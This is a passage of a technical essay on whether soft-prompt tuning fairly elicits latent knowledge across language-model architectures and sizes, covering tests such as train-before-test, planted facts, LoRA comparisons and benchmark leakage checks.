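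A fair ranking requires soft prompts to bring out about the same share of what each model knows. Let K be the share of questions that a model can answer under some permitted input, and e the fraction of those answers that its soft prompt elicits in the right form. Ignoring lucky guesses, the model scores e × K. Suppose K is 60% for model A and 55% for model B. If e is 0.85 for A and 0.98 for B, they score 51% and 54%, so B ranks higher even though A knows more. The ranking can be correct without either value of e being close to 1, but it will be wrong if B's value is more than about 9% higher than A's.

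No published study appears to have measured e across architectures. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who wanted a less resource-intensive alternative to fine-tuning and compared soft prompts with methods that train the weights. Those methods can add knowledge to a model, so a soft prompt may perform worse than they do even if it elicits all of the model's existing knowledge.

### Model size

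Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for T5 models of five sizes. Soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning in the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as size increased and closed at 11 billion parameters. At that size, soft prompts matched even a model fine-tuned on all the SuperGLUE tasks together, with over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of efficient fine-tuning methods, reports that soft prompts become comparable with full fine-tuning at about 10 billion parameters.

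Smaller models were also more sensitive to the training settings. According to the survey, performance leveled off at 20 vectors for the 783-million-parameter T5 model and at 5 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one, while the largest model did well with a single vector. Ten vectors would have been too few for the smallest of these models and more than enough for the other two. An evaluator who used the same settings for all three would probably have overstated the larger models' lead.

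These results may not fully apply to current models. Lester and colleagues trained for far longer than Erkan does, on tasks that fine-tuning can teach, whereas a soft prompt for evaluation mainly has to convey a format. T5 also processes its input with an encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, so the vectors computed at the soft prompt's positions depend on the question. In a left-to-right model, these vectors are the same for every question, so the soft prompt has less opportunity to adapt.

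The most extensive recent test is *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, which trained 256-vector prompts to make frozen models imitate versions trained with reinforcement learning. In 22 of 23 combinations of model and task, with models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, the soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Recovery didn't clearly depend on model size. On coding problems, it was 121% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 102% for a 14-billion-parameter one, so both soft prompts beat the versions they were imitating. The highest figure, 200%, came from a 27-billion-parameter model that had gained only 2.6 points from reinforcement learning, so it may be mostly noise.

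These results show that a good soft prompt existed for each model, but not that one fixed procedure would have found them all. The researchers used different training protocols for different models and reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks. They also tested no models with around a billion parameters, a size that developers often use to compare training datasets and at which the T5 results are most worrying.

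### Pretraining objective

Google pretrained T5 by span corruption, which replaces short stretches of text with markers and trains the model to write each missing stretch after its marker. For example, "The capital of Germany is Berlin" might become "The capital of [X] is [Y]", with the target "[X] Germany [Y] Berlin [Z]", where [Z] is a closing marker. Every target begins with a marker, so a model trained only in this way has never had to begin its output with anything else.

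When Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for these models, only two of the five sizes worked well. The smallest model outscored the next three. On many tasks those three never learned to write a permitted answer and scored 0%, usually because they copied part of the input or wrote nothing. The scores varied little over three runs, so bad luck doesn't explain the failures. Adding a marker to the start of the target answers to make them look more like the pretraining targets hardly helped.

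The researchers then trained the models further on ordinary next-token prediction. After 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as in the original pretraining, soft prompts worked reliably at every size. The largest model needed this extra training least and gave strong results even without it.

This is the clearest evidence that soft prompts can elicit very different shares of what models know. Fine-tuning easily overcomes the habit of writing markers, as Lester and colleagues point out, so the zeros can't mean the models had nothing useful in their weights. A ranking based on soft prompts would still have put a 77-million-parameter model above one with 2.8 billion. But the zeros came from generated text, and ranking the possible answers by log-likelihood might have shown that the larger models could tell right answers from wrong ones.

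Developers now pretrain most large language models on next-token prediction, so the problem is largely historical. It could return with models that learn by filling gaps, such as text-diffusion models, which start from masked text and complete it gradually. A milder version may also affect ordinary base models, since some have probably seen more questions with answers in pretraining than others. In Luan and colleagues' tests, base Qwen2.5-72B did far better than base Llama-3.1-70B when given a plain instruction and no examples. If the two models start that far apart, 80 training steps could be more than enough for Qwen but too few for Llama.

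### State-space models

A state-space model such as Mamba carries everything it has read in a state of fixed size, instead of attending to each earlier token. In the simplest version of such a layer, the state h and output y after token t are

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ and yₜ = C hₜ,

where xₜ is the input, A determines how much of the old state remains, B how the input enters the state, and C how the layer reads its output from the state. A soft prompt placed before the question can only change the state from which the layer starts to read the question. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, showed that if the soft prompt leaves behind a state p, the state t tokens later is

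hₜ′ = hₜ + Aᵗ p,

where hₜ is what the state would have been without the soft prompt. If A is 0.99 for some part of the state, 37% of the soft prompt's contribution remains after 100 tokens and 0.7% after 500. In Mamba, A varies with the input, so a layer can hold on to some information for longer, but Kang and colleagues note that the contribution still tends to shrink.

In a transformer, a token at the end of a long answer can still attend directly to the soft prompt. In a state-space model, the soft prompt's effect is weakest at that point. This difference matters for a benchmark like GSM8K, where the format requires unusual hash marks after the worked solution.

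Galim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models*, compared soft prompts with LoRA on Mamba and on Jamba, a hybrid that contains both transformer and Mamba layers. The tasks were language understanding (GLUE), turning data records into sentences (DART), summarizing chats (SAMSum), writing database queries (Spider) and classifying images written out as numbers (CIFAR-10 and CelebA). These are the scores for soft prompts and for LoRA applied to the linear projection matrices, where it worked best:

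| Task and measure | Mamba, soft prompt | Mamba, LoRA | Jamba, soft prompt | Jamba, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average score | 63.8 | 81.2 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| DART, BLEU | 39.8 | 49.5 | 6.3 | 37.8 |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-1 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| Spider, accuracy | 43.6 | 57.5 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 30.4 | 61.0 | 40.9 | 59.7 |
| CelebA, accuracy | 82.5 | 87.0 | 85.6 | 89.0 |

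On Mamba, soft prompts did worse than LoRA on every task, by from 0.8 points on chat summaries to 30.6 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gap is probably weak evidence about elicitation, because a language model is unlikely to have learned in pretraining to recognize a frog from a list of pixel values. It must have learned much of that through LoRA. The 17-point gap on GLUE is more relevant, but it comes from a Mamba model with only 130 million parameters. Soft prompts also trailed fine-tuning in transformers of that size, and the comparison doesn't include a transformer that small.

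Kang and colleagues tested several methods that help separate the possible causes. The percentages are the trained values as a share of the model's parameters, first for GLUE and then for Spider, where they used a larger Mamba model.

| Method | Where the trained values act | Trained share | GLUE | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Input, before the first token | 0.04%, 0.01% | 63.8 | 43.6 |
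| Initial-state tuning | Every layer's state, before the first token | 0.45%, 0.23% | 77.4 | 51.8 |
| State-offset tuning (state) | Every layer's state, again at every token | 0.45%, 0.23% | 78.5 | 57.4 |
| State-offset tuning (output) | Every layer's output, again at every token | 0.03%, 0.01% | 77.7 | 53.0 |

Initial-state tuning and the state version of state-offset tuning train the same number of values in the same layers. The main difference is that only initial-state tuning's contribution fades. Fading therefore seems to lower scores by about 1 point on GLUE, where the answers are short labels, and by about 6 on Spider, where they are whole queries.

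Fading can't explain why the soft prompt scored 13.6 points below initial-state tuning on GLUE, because both act only through the starting state. The fixed size of the state can't explain the gap either. Initial-state tuning sets every number in the state, nearly 600,000 in the smaller Mamba model, which is far more than ten vectors contain. The soft prompt's small number of trained values isn't the main cause either, since the output version of state-offset tuning trains slightly fewer and scores 77.7.

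The most likely remaining cause is that the soft prompt acts only at the input, while the other methods act in every layer. Li and Liang's method also did much worse in transformers when they restricted it to the input. Much of Mamba's deficit may therefore reflect a general weakness of soft prompts in small models. The part specific to state-space models is probably smaller than the comparison with LoRA suggests. It should matter most for long questions and long answers, and would make these models appear to know less than equally knowledgeable transformers.

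Moving the vectors closer to the answer might help. Yoshimura and colleagues built three versions for Vim, a Mamba model for images, with the vectors at the beginning, at equal intervals or at the end. They had reason to expect position to matter, since Vim's designers had improved its accuracy by moving a classification token from the start of the sequence to the middle. But Kang and colleagues point out that the influence of vectors placed after the question also fades as the model writes its answer. They describe a version that moves the vectors to the end again after every new token, and show that in a state-space model this is equivalent to state-offset tuning.

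An evaluator would then have to decide whether to move the vectors for transformers too, although Li and Liang found that they worked slightly better at the front in those models. Using the same position for every model could favor one architecture, but choosing the best position for each would mean no longer using a single procedure.

### Hybrid attention and mixture-of-experts models

Jamba's attention layers let answer tokens attend directly to the soft prompt, which may be why soft prompts compared better with LoRA on Jamba than on Mamba. On Jamba, soft prompts scored nearly the same as LoRA on GLUE and chat summaries, and 5.6 points higher on database queries. But the comparison favored soft prompts, because Galim and colleagues applied LoRA only to Jamba's Mamba layers, while a soft prompt also acts through the attention layers.

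On DART, the soft prompt scored 6.3 on BLEU, compared with 37.8 for LoRA. The gap was much smaller on METEOR, another measure of overlap with reference texts (54.1 versus 68.9). BLEU penalizes extra words more heavily, so the model may have written the right content and then kept writing. If so, the soft prompt failed to teach the model the format, which is all an evaluator needs it to do.

Other hybrids mix full attention with sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. If the window covers 128 tokens, the 200th token of an answer can't attend to the soft prompt in the sliding-window layers. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, alternates the two kinds of layer. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, the model's answer tokens drew on the soft prompt mainly in early layers with full attention, yet the best soft prompt still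 recovered 96% of the reinforcement-learning gain in mathematics. A soft prompt can therefore work in a model with limited attention if enough layers can still reach it.

The same experiments show no sign that soft prompts work less well in mixture-of-experts models, although the design could make them harder to train. Each layer of such a model contains many feed-forward networks, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The gradient passes only through the selected networks, so it gives no direct information about how the others would have responded. Recovery was nevertheless 99.8% in a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, compared with 96.2% in a conventional 8-billion-parameter model from the same series. However, the models also differ in size, and the evaluation used 256 vectors, not ten.

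### Embedding width

A soft prompt of ten vectors contains more numbers in a model with wider embeddings, and larger models don't always have wider embeddings. GPT-OSS has 20 billion parameters but narrower embeddings than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

| Model | Width | Numbers in 10 vectors | Vectors needed for about 40,960 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 77 million parameters | 512 | 5,120 | 80 |
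| T5, 248 million | 768 | 7,680 | 53 |
| T5, 783 million | 1,024 | 10,240 | 40 |
| T5, 2.8 billion | 2,048 | 20,480 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 2,880 | 28,800 | 14 |
| T5, 11 billion | 4,096 | 40,960 | 10 |

Giving every model the same total of trained numbers would not make elicitation equal. T5's performance leveled off at 20,480 trained numbers in the 783-million-parameter model and 10,240 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. (The survey gives about 20,000 for both, but Lester and colleagues' own table gives 10,240 for the second.) The largest model did well with 4,096. Larger models therefore needed fewer trained numbers as well as fewer vectors, so width can't be the whole reason for their advantage.

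How much the soft prompt's length matters also depends on the task. For GPT-OSS in mathematics, recovery was 51% with 2 vectors, 74% with 8, 90% with 32, 93% with 256 and 88% with 512. The score was still rising quickly at around ten vectors, so a model with somewhat wider vectors might have gained a noticeable advantage. Teaching a format probably takes fewer vectors, since ten were enough in Erkan's experiments. A fixed count should therefore favor wide models slightly on simple benchmarks, and more on benchmarks where the soft prompt also changes how a model reasons.

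### Embedding scale and the learning rate

Models also differ in the scale of their embeddings, which affects how quickly a soft prompt can learn. If two models compute the same function, but the second has embeddings c times larger and divides them by c in its first step, the second model's soft prompt has to move c times as far to have the same effect. Its gradient is also c times smaller, because a change of a given size affects the output less. Under plain gradient descent, training is therefore c² times slower, or 100 times slower if the embeddings are ten times larger.

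Optimizers such as AdamW reduce the problem by rescaling the gradient, so that each number in the soft prompt typically moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001, a number can move by about 0.08 in 80 steps. That is four times a typical embedding value of 0.02, but only 8% of a typical value of 1. Short training makes this worse, because the soft prompt for a model with large embeddings has too few steps to change enough. Raising the learning rate for both models could make training unstable in the one with small embeddings.

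GPT-OSS may be a real example, since its soft-prompt vectors barely changed direction during training, while those of five other models changed much more. Large embeddings would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the training settings, and the paper doesn't give a cause. The GPT-OSS soft prompt still worked well, so a small change in direction doesn't always mean poor training.

This bias favors whichever models resemble the one on which the evaluator chose the learning rate, so it doesn't consistently favor a particular size or design. The optimizer and the stopping point can have similar effects. In the same paper, switching from AdamW to the Muon optimizer, with a learning rate suited to Muon, raised one model's average over four benchmarks from 66.6% to 67.7%. In a separate run on GPT-OSS, recovery peaked at 92.6% after 180 updates and fell to 85.7% by the end of training.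 A fixed number of steps may therefore stop one model near its peak and another well before or after its own.

### Tokenization

The tokenizer also affects training. One model may represent "#### 16" as two tokens, while another uses a token for each hash mark and digit. The second model has more chances to depart from the format, but most of the extra tokens are easy to predict, because after three hash marks a fourth is nearly certain. It is hard to say which model this favors, and the effect is probably small.

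Tokenization has a clearer effect on the soft prompt's starting values. When Lester and colleagues initialized the vectors from the possible answers, they averaged the token embeddings of any answer that took several tokens. A model with a single token for "Berlin" therefore starts from a vector that occurred often in its training, which gives it a small advantage over a model that splits the word and starts from an average that never occurred in training.

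In a state-space model, splitting text into more tokens also gives the soft prompt's effect longer to fade. Suppose one tokenizer turns a Norwegian question into 200 tokens and another, designed mainly for English, turns it into 260. If A is 0.99, 13% of the soft prompt's contribution remains at the end of the question with the first tokenizer and 7% with the second.

### Comparisons within and between model families

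Most of these differences cancel out when a developer compares training datasets using models of the same design. The models share a size, width, tokenizer and pretraining objective, so one procedure should suit them about equally well. Some bias may remain if one dataset contains more questions with answers, because a model trained on it may need less tuning. Still, soft-prompt evaluation is best suited to this kind of comparison, and the claim that it is fair is most plausible here.

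Rankings across model families are less reliable. The biases can add up, since a small state-space model with narrow embeddings would have three disadvantages against a large transformer. Format-following accuracy provides a partial check, because formatting errors have little effect when both models score close to 100%. In Erkan's experiments it ranged from 90% to 100%, so formatting errors could take up to ten points more from one model than from another, enough to reverse the order of two models with similar knowledge. Even if two models followed the format equally well, the comparison could still be biased on tasks like mathematics, where a soft prompt that trains well can also lead a model to check its work.

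## Tests needed for a fair comparison across models

When an evaluator tunes a soft prompt for a model, the resulting score is roughly K × e, where K is the share of questions the model can answer and e is the share of those answers that the prompt elicits. The evaluator sees only the score. A score of 48% could come from a model that can answer 50% of the questions and gives 96% of those answers, or from one that can answer 80% and gives 60%. More test questions make the score more precise, but they don't separate K from e. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Solving it requires another kind of evidence, such as a second way of eliciting answers or a set of facts that the model is sure to have learned.

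### Equal shares and equal budgets

Elicitation is fair to a group of models on a given benchmark if e is the same for all of them. A complete definition also has to cover the questions a model can't answer from its own knowledge, because it will get some of them right by guessing or with help from the tuning. If t is the share of those questions that it gets right, then

score = eK + t(1 − K).

On a four-option test, guessing alone makes t about 25%. If e and t are the same for every model, and e is larger than t, a higher score always means a higher K, so the ranking is correct.

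Erkan's protocol instead gives every model the same budget of vectors, steps and examples. An equal budget is easy to check, and it stops an evaluator from trying harder with a favored model. But it leads to equal shares only if all the models respond to soft-prompt training at the same rate, which is doubtful because they differ in size, architecture and embedding scale. A fair procedure might have to train one model for 80 steps and another for 300. The evaluator can still avoid favoritism by fixing a rule in advance, such as training until the validation score stops improving, and applying it to every model.

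### Agreement with post-trained rankings

Erkan tested whether soft-prompt scores predict how good a model will be after post-training. The researchers ranked base models by their scores, ranked the post-trained versions of the same models, and counted the swaps of neighboring models needed to turn one ranking into the other. For example, turning A, B, C into C, A, B takes two swaps. According to the paper's abstract, soft prompts predicted the post-trained ranking more reliably than zero-shot or few-shot prompting. The blog post describes one ranking based on near-zero scores as badly scrambled, at about 11 swaps, with Ministral-14B dropping to last place.

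Two rankings of n models can differ by at most n(n − 1)/2 adjacent swaps, and a random order differs from a given ranking by half that many on average. For the study's seven models, the maximum is 21 and the average is 10.5, so a ranking that is 11 swaps off is no better than a random order. About 3.5% of random orders of seven models come within four swaps of any given ranking, so a soft-prompt ranking would have to come at least that close before chance became an unlikely explanation.

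Near-zero scores also produce ties, and Erkan warns that the sorting program breaks them alphabetically. If a zero-shot or few-shot ranking matches the post-trained one, the match may therefore depend on the models' names. An evaluator could avoid this by averaging the swap count over every way of breaking the ties, but these baselines would still be easy to beat. Log-likelihood scoring would be a harder test, as would few-shot prompts with a suitable template and stopping rule, because base models don't all score near zero with them.

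Even a perfect match with the post-trained ranking wouldn't prove that the comparison is fair, because soft prompts and post-training may both elicit too little from the same models. In the previous section's example, model A can answer more questions than model B but scores 51% to B's 54%, because soft prompts elicit less of what it knows. If post-training also elicits less from A and leaves it at 52%, with B at 54%, the rankings agree, but both put B first even though A knows more. A developer who wants the better post-trained model can still use the soft-prompt ranking, but someone who wants to know which model learned more in pretraining can't. A fair measure can also disagree with the post-trained ranking, since developers post-train their models on different data and with varying success.

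*How2Everything* found that better base checkpoints consistently became better models after reinforcement learning, which gives some support to the idea that quality before post-training carries over. But earlier and later checkpoints of one model differ a great deal, and outcomes are harder to predict when models are similar. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compared 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model, or 1,225 pairs. Few-shot scores predicted which model in a pair would do better after fine-tuning about 70% of the time, and a combination of measures did so about 75% of the time. Perplexity did worse than chance. Developers choosing between training datasets also have to compare similar models, so a more useful test of soft prompts would count correctly ordered pairs among many similar models rather than swaps among seven.

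### Train-before-test

Train-before-test gives every model the same task-specific training, usually by updating its weights, and compares the models only afterwards. The idea comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, which they first posted in July 2024. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and fitted the formula

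A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation in pretraining, cₑ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above the chance level r, and α is how steeply it then rises. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

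The researchers then fine-tuned every model, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the training than newer ones, probably because developers had begun to put instructions and question-and-answer text into pretraining, so the newer models had already been trained on the task.

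To check the method, the researchers gave some models an advantage with a known cause and tried to remove it. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

On multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the question format had almost as much effect as training. In the cloze form of MMLU, the newer models' advantage was 0.8 points and not significant. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the newer models had no real advantage in the cloze form but led by 12 points when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Any study of soft prompts on such benchmarks should therefore include the cloze form as a baseline, since it takes little compute.

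Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the approach to 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks. They tried three learning rates for every model on every benchmark and chose the best checkpoint on validation data. To compare the rankings from two benchmarks, they used Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, it can be calculated from the number of swaps s:

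τ = 1 − 4s / (n(n − 1)).

The rank correlation τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 without training to 0.76 with it, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This means that, on average, two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. On one question-answering benchmark, the base version of Gemma-2-9B ranked first before training and the post-trained version ranked 17th. After training, they ranked first and second.

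Agreement between benchmarks shows that a procedure is reliable, but not that it is fair. If a procedure always elicited 95% of what large models know and 75% of what small ones know, it would rank models consistently across benchmarks, but it would get the order wrong whenever a small model knew slightly more than a large one. Zhang and colleagues also found that a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after training, up from 70%, and that this factor increased with pretraining computation. Knowledge probably increases with computation, but the ease of fine-tuning may too.

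The researchers left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than 20% of the models. That was reasonable for their purposes, but these benchmarks would be especially useful for studying fairness because they could show which kinds of model the training fails on.

Base models' perplexity before any training also predicted their ranking after it, with an average τ of 0.78, meaning that about 89% of pairs were ordered correctly. This seems to contradict perplexity's poor result among the 50 variants of one model. The likely explanation is that the models Zhang and colleagues tested ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such large differences in size make most pairs easy to order.

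Zhang and colleagues say that train-before-test measures a model's "potential". They trained on up to 50,000 examples for five epochs, which is enough to teach a model new facts and methods, so its potential can be higher than K. Potential is the more relevant measure for a developer who plans to fine-tune the model anyway. A short soft-prompt run is better for an evaluator who wants to find out what the model already knows.

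### Reinforcement learning with majority votes

The scores from train-before-test depend on the training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, March 2026) reports fine-tuning a small math model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and the model's accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by over 16%. The paper proposes a version that needs only one labeled example. Reinforcement learning first rewards the model for answering that example correctly, which teaches it the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's questions 32 times without seeing the correct answers, and the training rewards the responses that match its most common answer.

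With this training, the correlation between the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of math problems, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Choosing a different labeled example changed accuracy by less than 1%. The researchers also trained several models on half of a 500-question benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so overfitting to the practice questions was not a serious problem.

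The method reduced some gaps between models. On competition problems, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while a version fine-tuned for reasoning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, so the gap shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. However, the starting scores come from earlier papers, so different prompts and settings may account for part of the change.

Every target answer except the one in the single labeled example comes from the model itself, so training can't copy answers from a labeled dataset. Training makes the model give its most common answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is right. If a model answers "16" in 14 of 32 attempts and gives no other answer more than ten times, training will push it toward 16 every time. This can fail badly on unfamiliar tasks. On a clinical benchmark, a model trained without the labeled example diagnosed appendicitis in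 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%.

On GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary evaluation for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while train-before-test with supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long. The procedure doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where correct responses rarely match one another, but it would be a good check on soft prompts for mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

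### Measuring the elicited share with planted facts

Adapters that add a constant shift to every layer worked well in models from seven families, which is some reason to expect similar values of e among ordinary transformers. But soft prompts act only at the input, so the evaluator would have to measure e for soft prompts directly. One way is to add facts to a training text, then train models of different architectures on it from scratch with the same tokenizer. The facts could be the invented birthdays suggested earlier, each repeated in several wordings. Each architecture would also need a control model trained on the same text without the birthdays.

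Models with different architectures may store different numbers of facts even when trained on the same text. If a transformer stores more birthdays than a state-space model of the same size, the state-space model should score lower. The evaluator therefore needs a separate test of storage. The simplest is to give each model the opening of a sentence exactly as it appeared in training, such as "Ada Quill was born on", and check whether the right date is the most probable of all 365.

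The evaluator would then tune a soft prompt on 640 of the people and test it on, say, 4,000 others, asking for the dates in a benchmark's format. Suppose the transformer has stored 3,000 of the 4,000 birthdays and gives 2,850 of them, so e is 95%. The state-space model has stored 2,400 and gives 1,920, so e is 80%. Their scores, 71% and 48%, differ by 23 points, but the shares of birthdays they have stored differ by only 15 points. The storage test may miss facts that a model could give under another input, so the true values of e could be lower. Counting a fact as stored if any of several methods retrieves it would reduce this error.

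The results would apply most directly to factual recall in small models, because training many large models from scratch is too expensive. For mathematics and other skills, the evaluator could take existing open models and deliberately give copies of them an advantage in format, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with task data. The evaluator trains a copy of each model to answer unrelated questions in the benchmark's format, then tunes a soft prompt for both the copy and the original. Their scores should then be about the same. If the copy still scores higher in one architecture but not in another, soft prompts don't remove formatting problems equally well in both.

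### Tuning every model enough

An evaluator should search the same number of learning rates for every model, scaling the rates to the typical size of that model's embedding values. Six learning rates, each three times the one before, cover a 243-fold range. With three random seeds for each rate, that is 18 runs, or about 27 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters at the speed Erkan reports. Repeating the search for five different numbers of vectors would bring the total to 90 runs and take a little over two hours, which is still little compute compared with post-training.

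After choosing the settings on validation questions, the evaluator should train the soft prompt again with new seeds and report the average score. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds, five seeds per model give a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between two models, so a one-point lead could still be due to the seeds.

The evaluator should also plot each model's score against the number of training steps and the number of vectors. Nordby expects different behaviors to need different numbers of vectors, so one benchmark's curve can't stand in for another's. These are the results to look for in each test:

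| Test | Evidence of fairness | Evidence of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate search | Each model's best rate lies inside the range | One model's best rate lies at the edge, so a better one may exist outside it |
| Several seeds | The order of the models stays the same | The order changes with the seed |
| More training steps | Every model's score has leveled off | One model's score is still rising |
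| More vectors | Extra vectors help no model, or all about equally | Extra vectors help one model much more than the others |
| Planted facts | Each model gives about the same share of its stored facts | The shares differ |
| Twins without the facts | Scores stay near chance | Scores rise, so the tuning data give away answers |
| Planted format advantage | The copy and the original score about the same | The copy stays ahead |
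| Second elicitation method | Every model gains about the same proportion | One model gains much more than the others |

A rising curve is ambiguous because longer training and extra vectors can teach a model more as well as elicit what it already knows. The twins help distinguish the two, because tuning can't elicit facts they never learned. If a model's score rises between steps 80 and 300 while its twin's stays flat, the extra steps are probably eliciting more of what the model knows.

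### Comparing soft prompts with LoRA

LoRA is a natural choice for the second elicitation method because it is widely available and often works where soft prompts don't. *PEFT-Bench* comes with a framework, PEFT-Factory, that runs different tuning methods under the same evaluation setup, which would save an evaluator much of the work.

In an invented example, models A and B answer 1,000 questions. With soft prompts, A scores 48% and B 46%. If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so A's lead is weak evidence that A knows more. With LoRA, A scores 49% and B 58%. If LoRA taught the models nothing and guessing played no part, A knows the answers to at least 49% of the questions and B to at least 58%. In that case, the soft prompts elicited at most 98% of the answers A knows and at most 79% of those B knows, and A ranked first only because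 the soft prompts worked less well on B.

But LoRA may have taught B some of the answers. To find out, the evaluator would need to test both a soft prompt and LoRA on a version of B that lacks the relevant facts but is otherwise the same. If LoRA scores 1 point higher than the soft prompt there, teaching explains little of B's 12-point gain. If it scores 11 points higher, teaching could explain nearly all of the gain, and the two models are too close to rank. A difference of 6 points would leave B at about 52%, probably still ahead of A. That estimate assumes that LoRA teaches as much to a model that already has some of the facts as to one that has none.

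No such version of B exists for an ordinary public benchmark. The evaluator would have to estimate how much a model learns from LoRA training by using planted facts in models of the same architecture and other controls, such as shuffled labels.

Suppose LoRA had instead raised A to 58% and B to 56%. The soft prompts would then have elicited about 83% of A's answers and 82% of B's. The comparison would have been fair, even though the soft prompts missed a good deal of what both models know, because they would have missed a similar share for each.

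Agreement between the two methods isn't conclusive, because both might miss the same knowledge or teach the same answers. Majority-vote training would be a useful third method because its target answers come almost entirely from the model.

### Leaked test questions

Better elicitation can't correct for test questions that appeared in a model's training data. Under the operational definition, a memorized test answer counts as latent knowledge, and a good soft prompt will elicit it. If the questions were in only one model's training data, the comparison is misleading even if e is the same for both models.

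*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with any options and the reference answer, when none of this was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the math problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, 0% and 0.8% of the same three sets.

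The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is severe because it assumes that the model would have failed every leaked question. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the highest possible score after the adjustment was 19.9%. ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the problems it did not reproduce and about 92% of those it did. Either it can solve most such problems without memorizing them, or it has also memorized many that the test didn't detect. Comparing all four models only on questions that none of them reproduced would be fairer, but would leave only a handful for HumanEval.

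Leaked text doesn't always raise scores by much. *How2Everything* deliberately and heavily contaminated a model's training data, and the model's score for writing instructions rose by only 3 points. That task allows many valid responses, so remembering one source document helps less than remembering the answer to a math problem.

Soft-prompt tuning can hide signs that test questions leaked into a model's training data, because the test for leaks lets the model write past its answer and tuning teaches it to stop. An evaluator should therefore look for leaks before tuning. Tuning might also raise a contaminated model's score more than a clean one's, because the tuning questions share a layout with the test questions that the contaminated model memorized. The best protection is to test on questions written after the models' release. Altered versions of the old questions, like those in *RE-IMAGINE*,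 are an easier substitute.

### Models with closed weights

Outside evaluators can't run most of these tests on commercial models whose developers withhold the weights. Some companies offer fine-tuning, but few let customers train a soft prompt. Evaluators who can't see the training settings also can't be sure that two companies' services train equally well. Zhang and colleagues put the responsibility on the providers, and argue that demand for train-before-test would give them a reason to make their models easier to fine-tune. A developer could also run an agreed protocol itself and publish the curves, seeds and controls, but outsiders would have to trust the results.

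Until then, evaluators should keep closed models out of soft-prompt rankings. An open model scored with a tuned soft prompt would have an advantage over a closed model scored with a written prompt. If a ranking has to include both, evaluators should give every model the same written prompts and report the open models' soft-prompt scores in a separate table.
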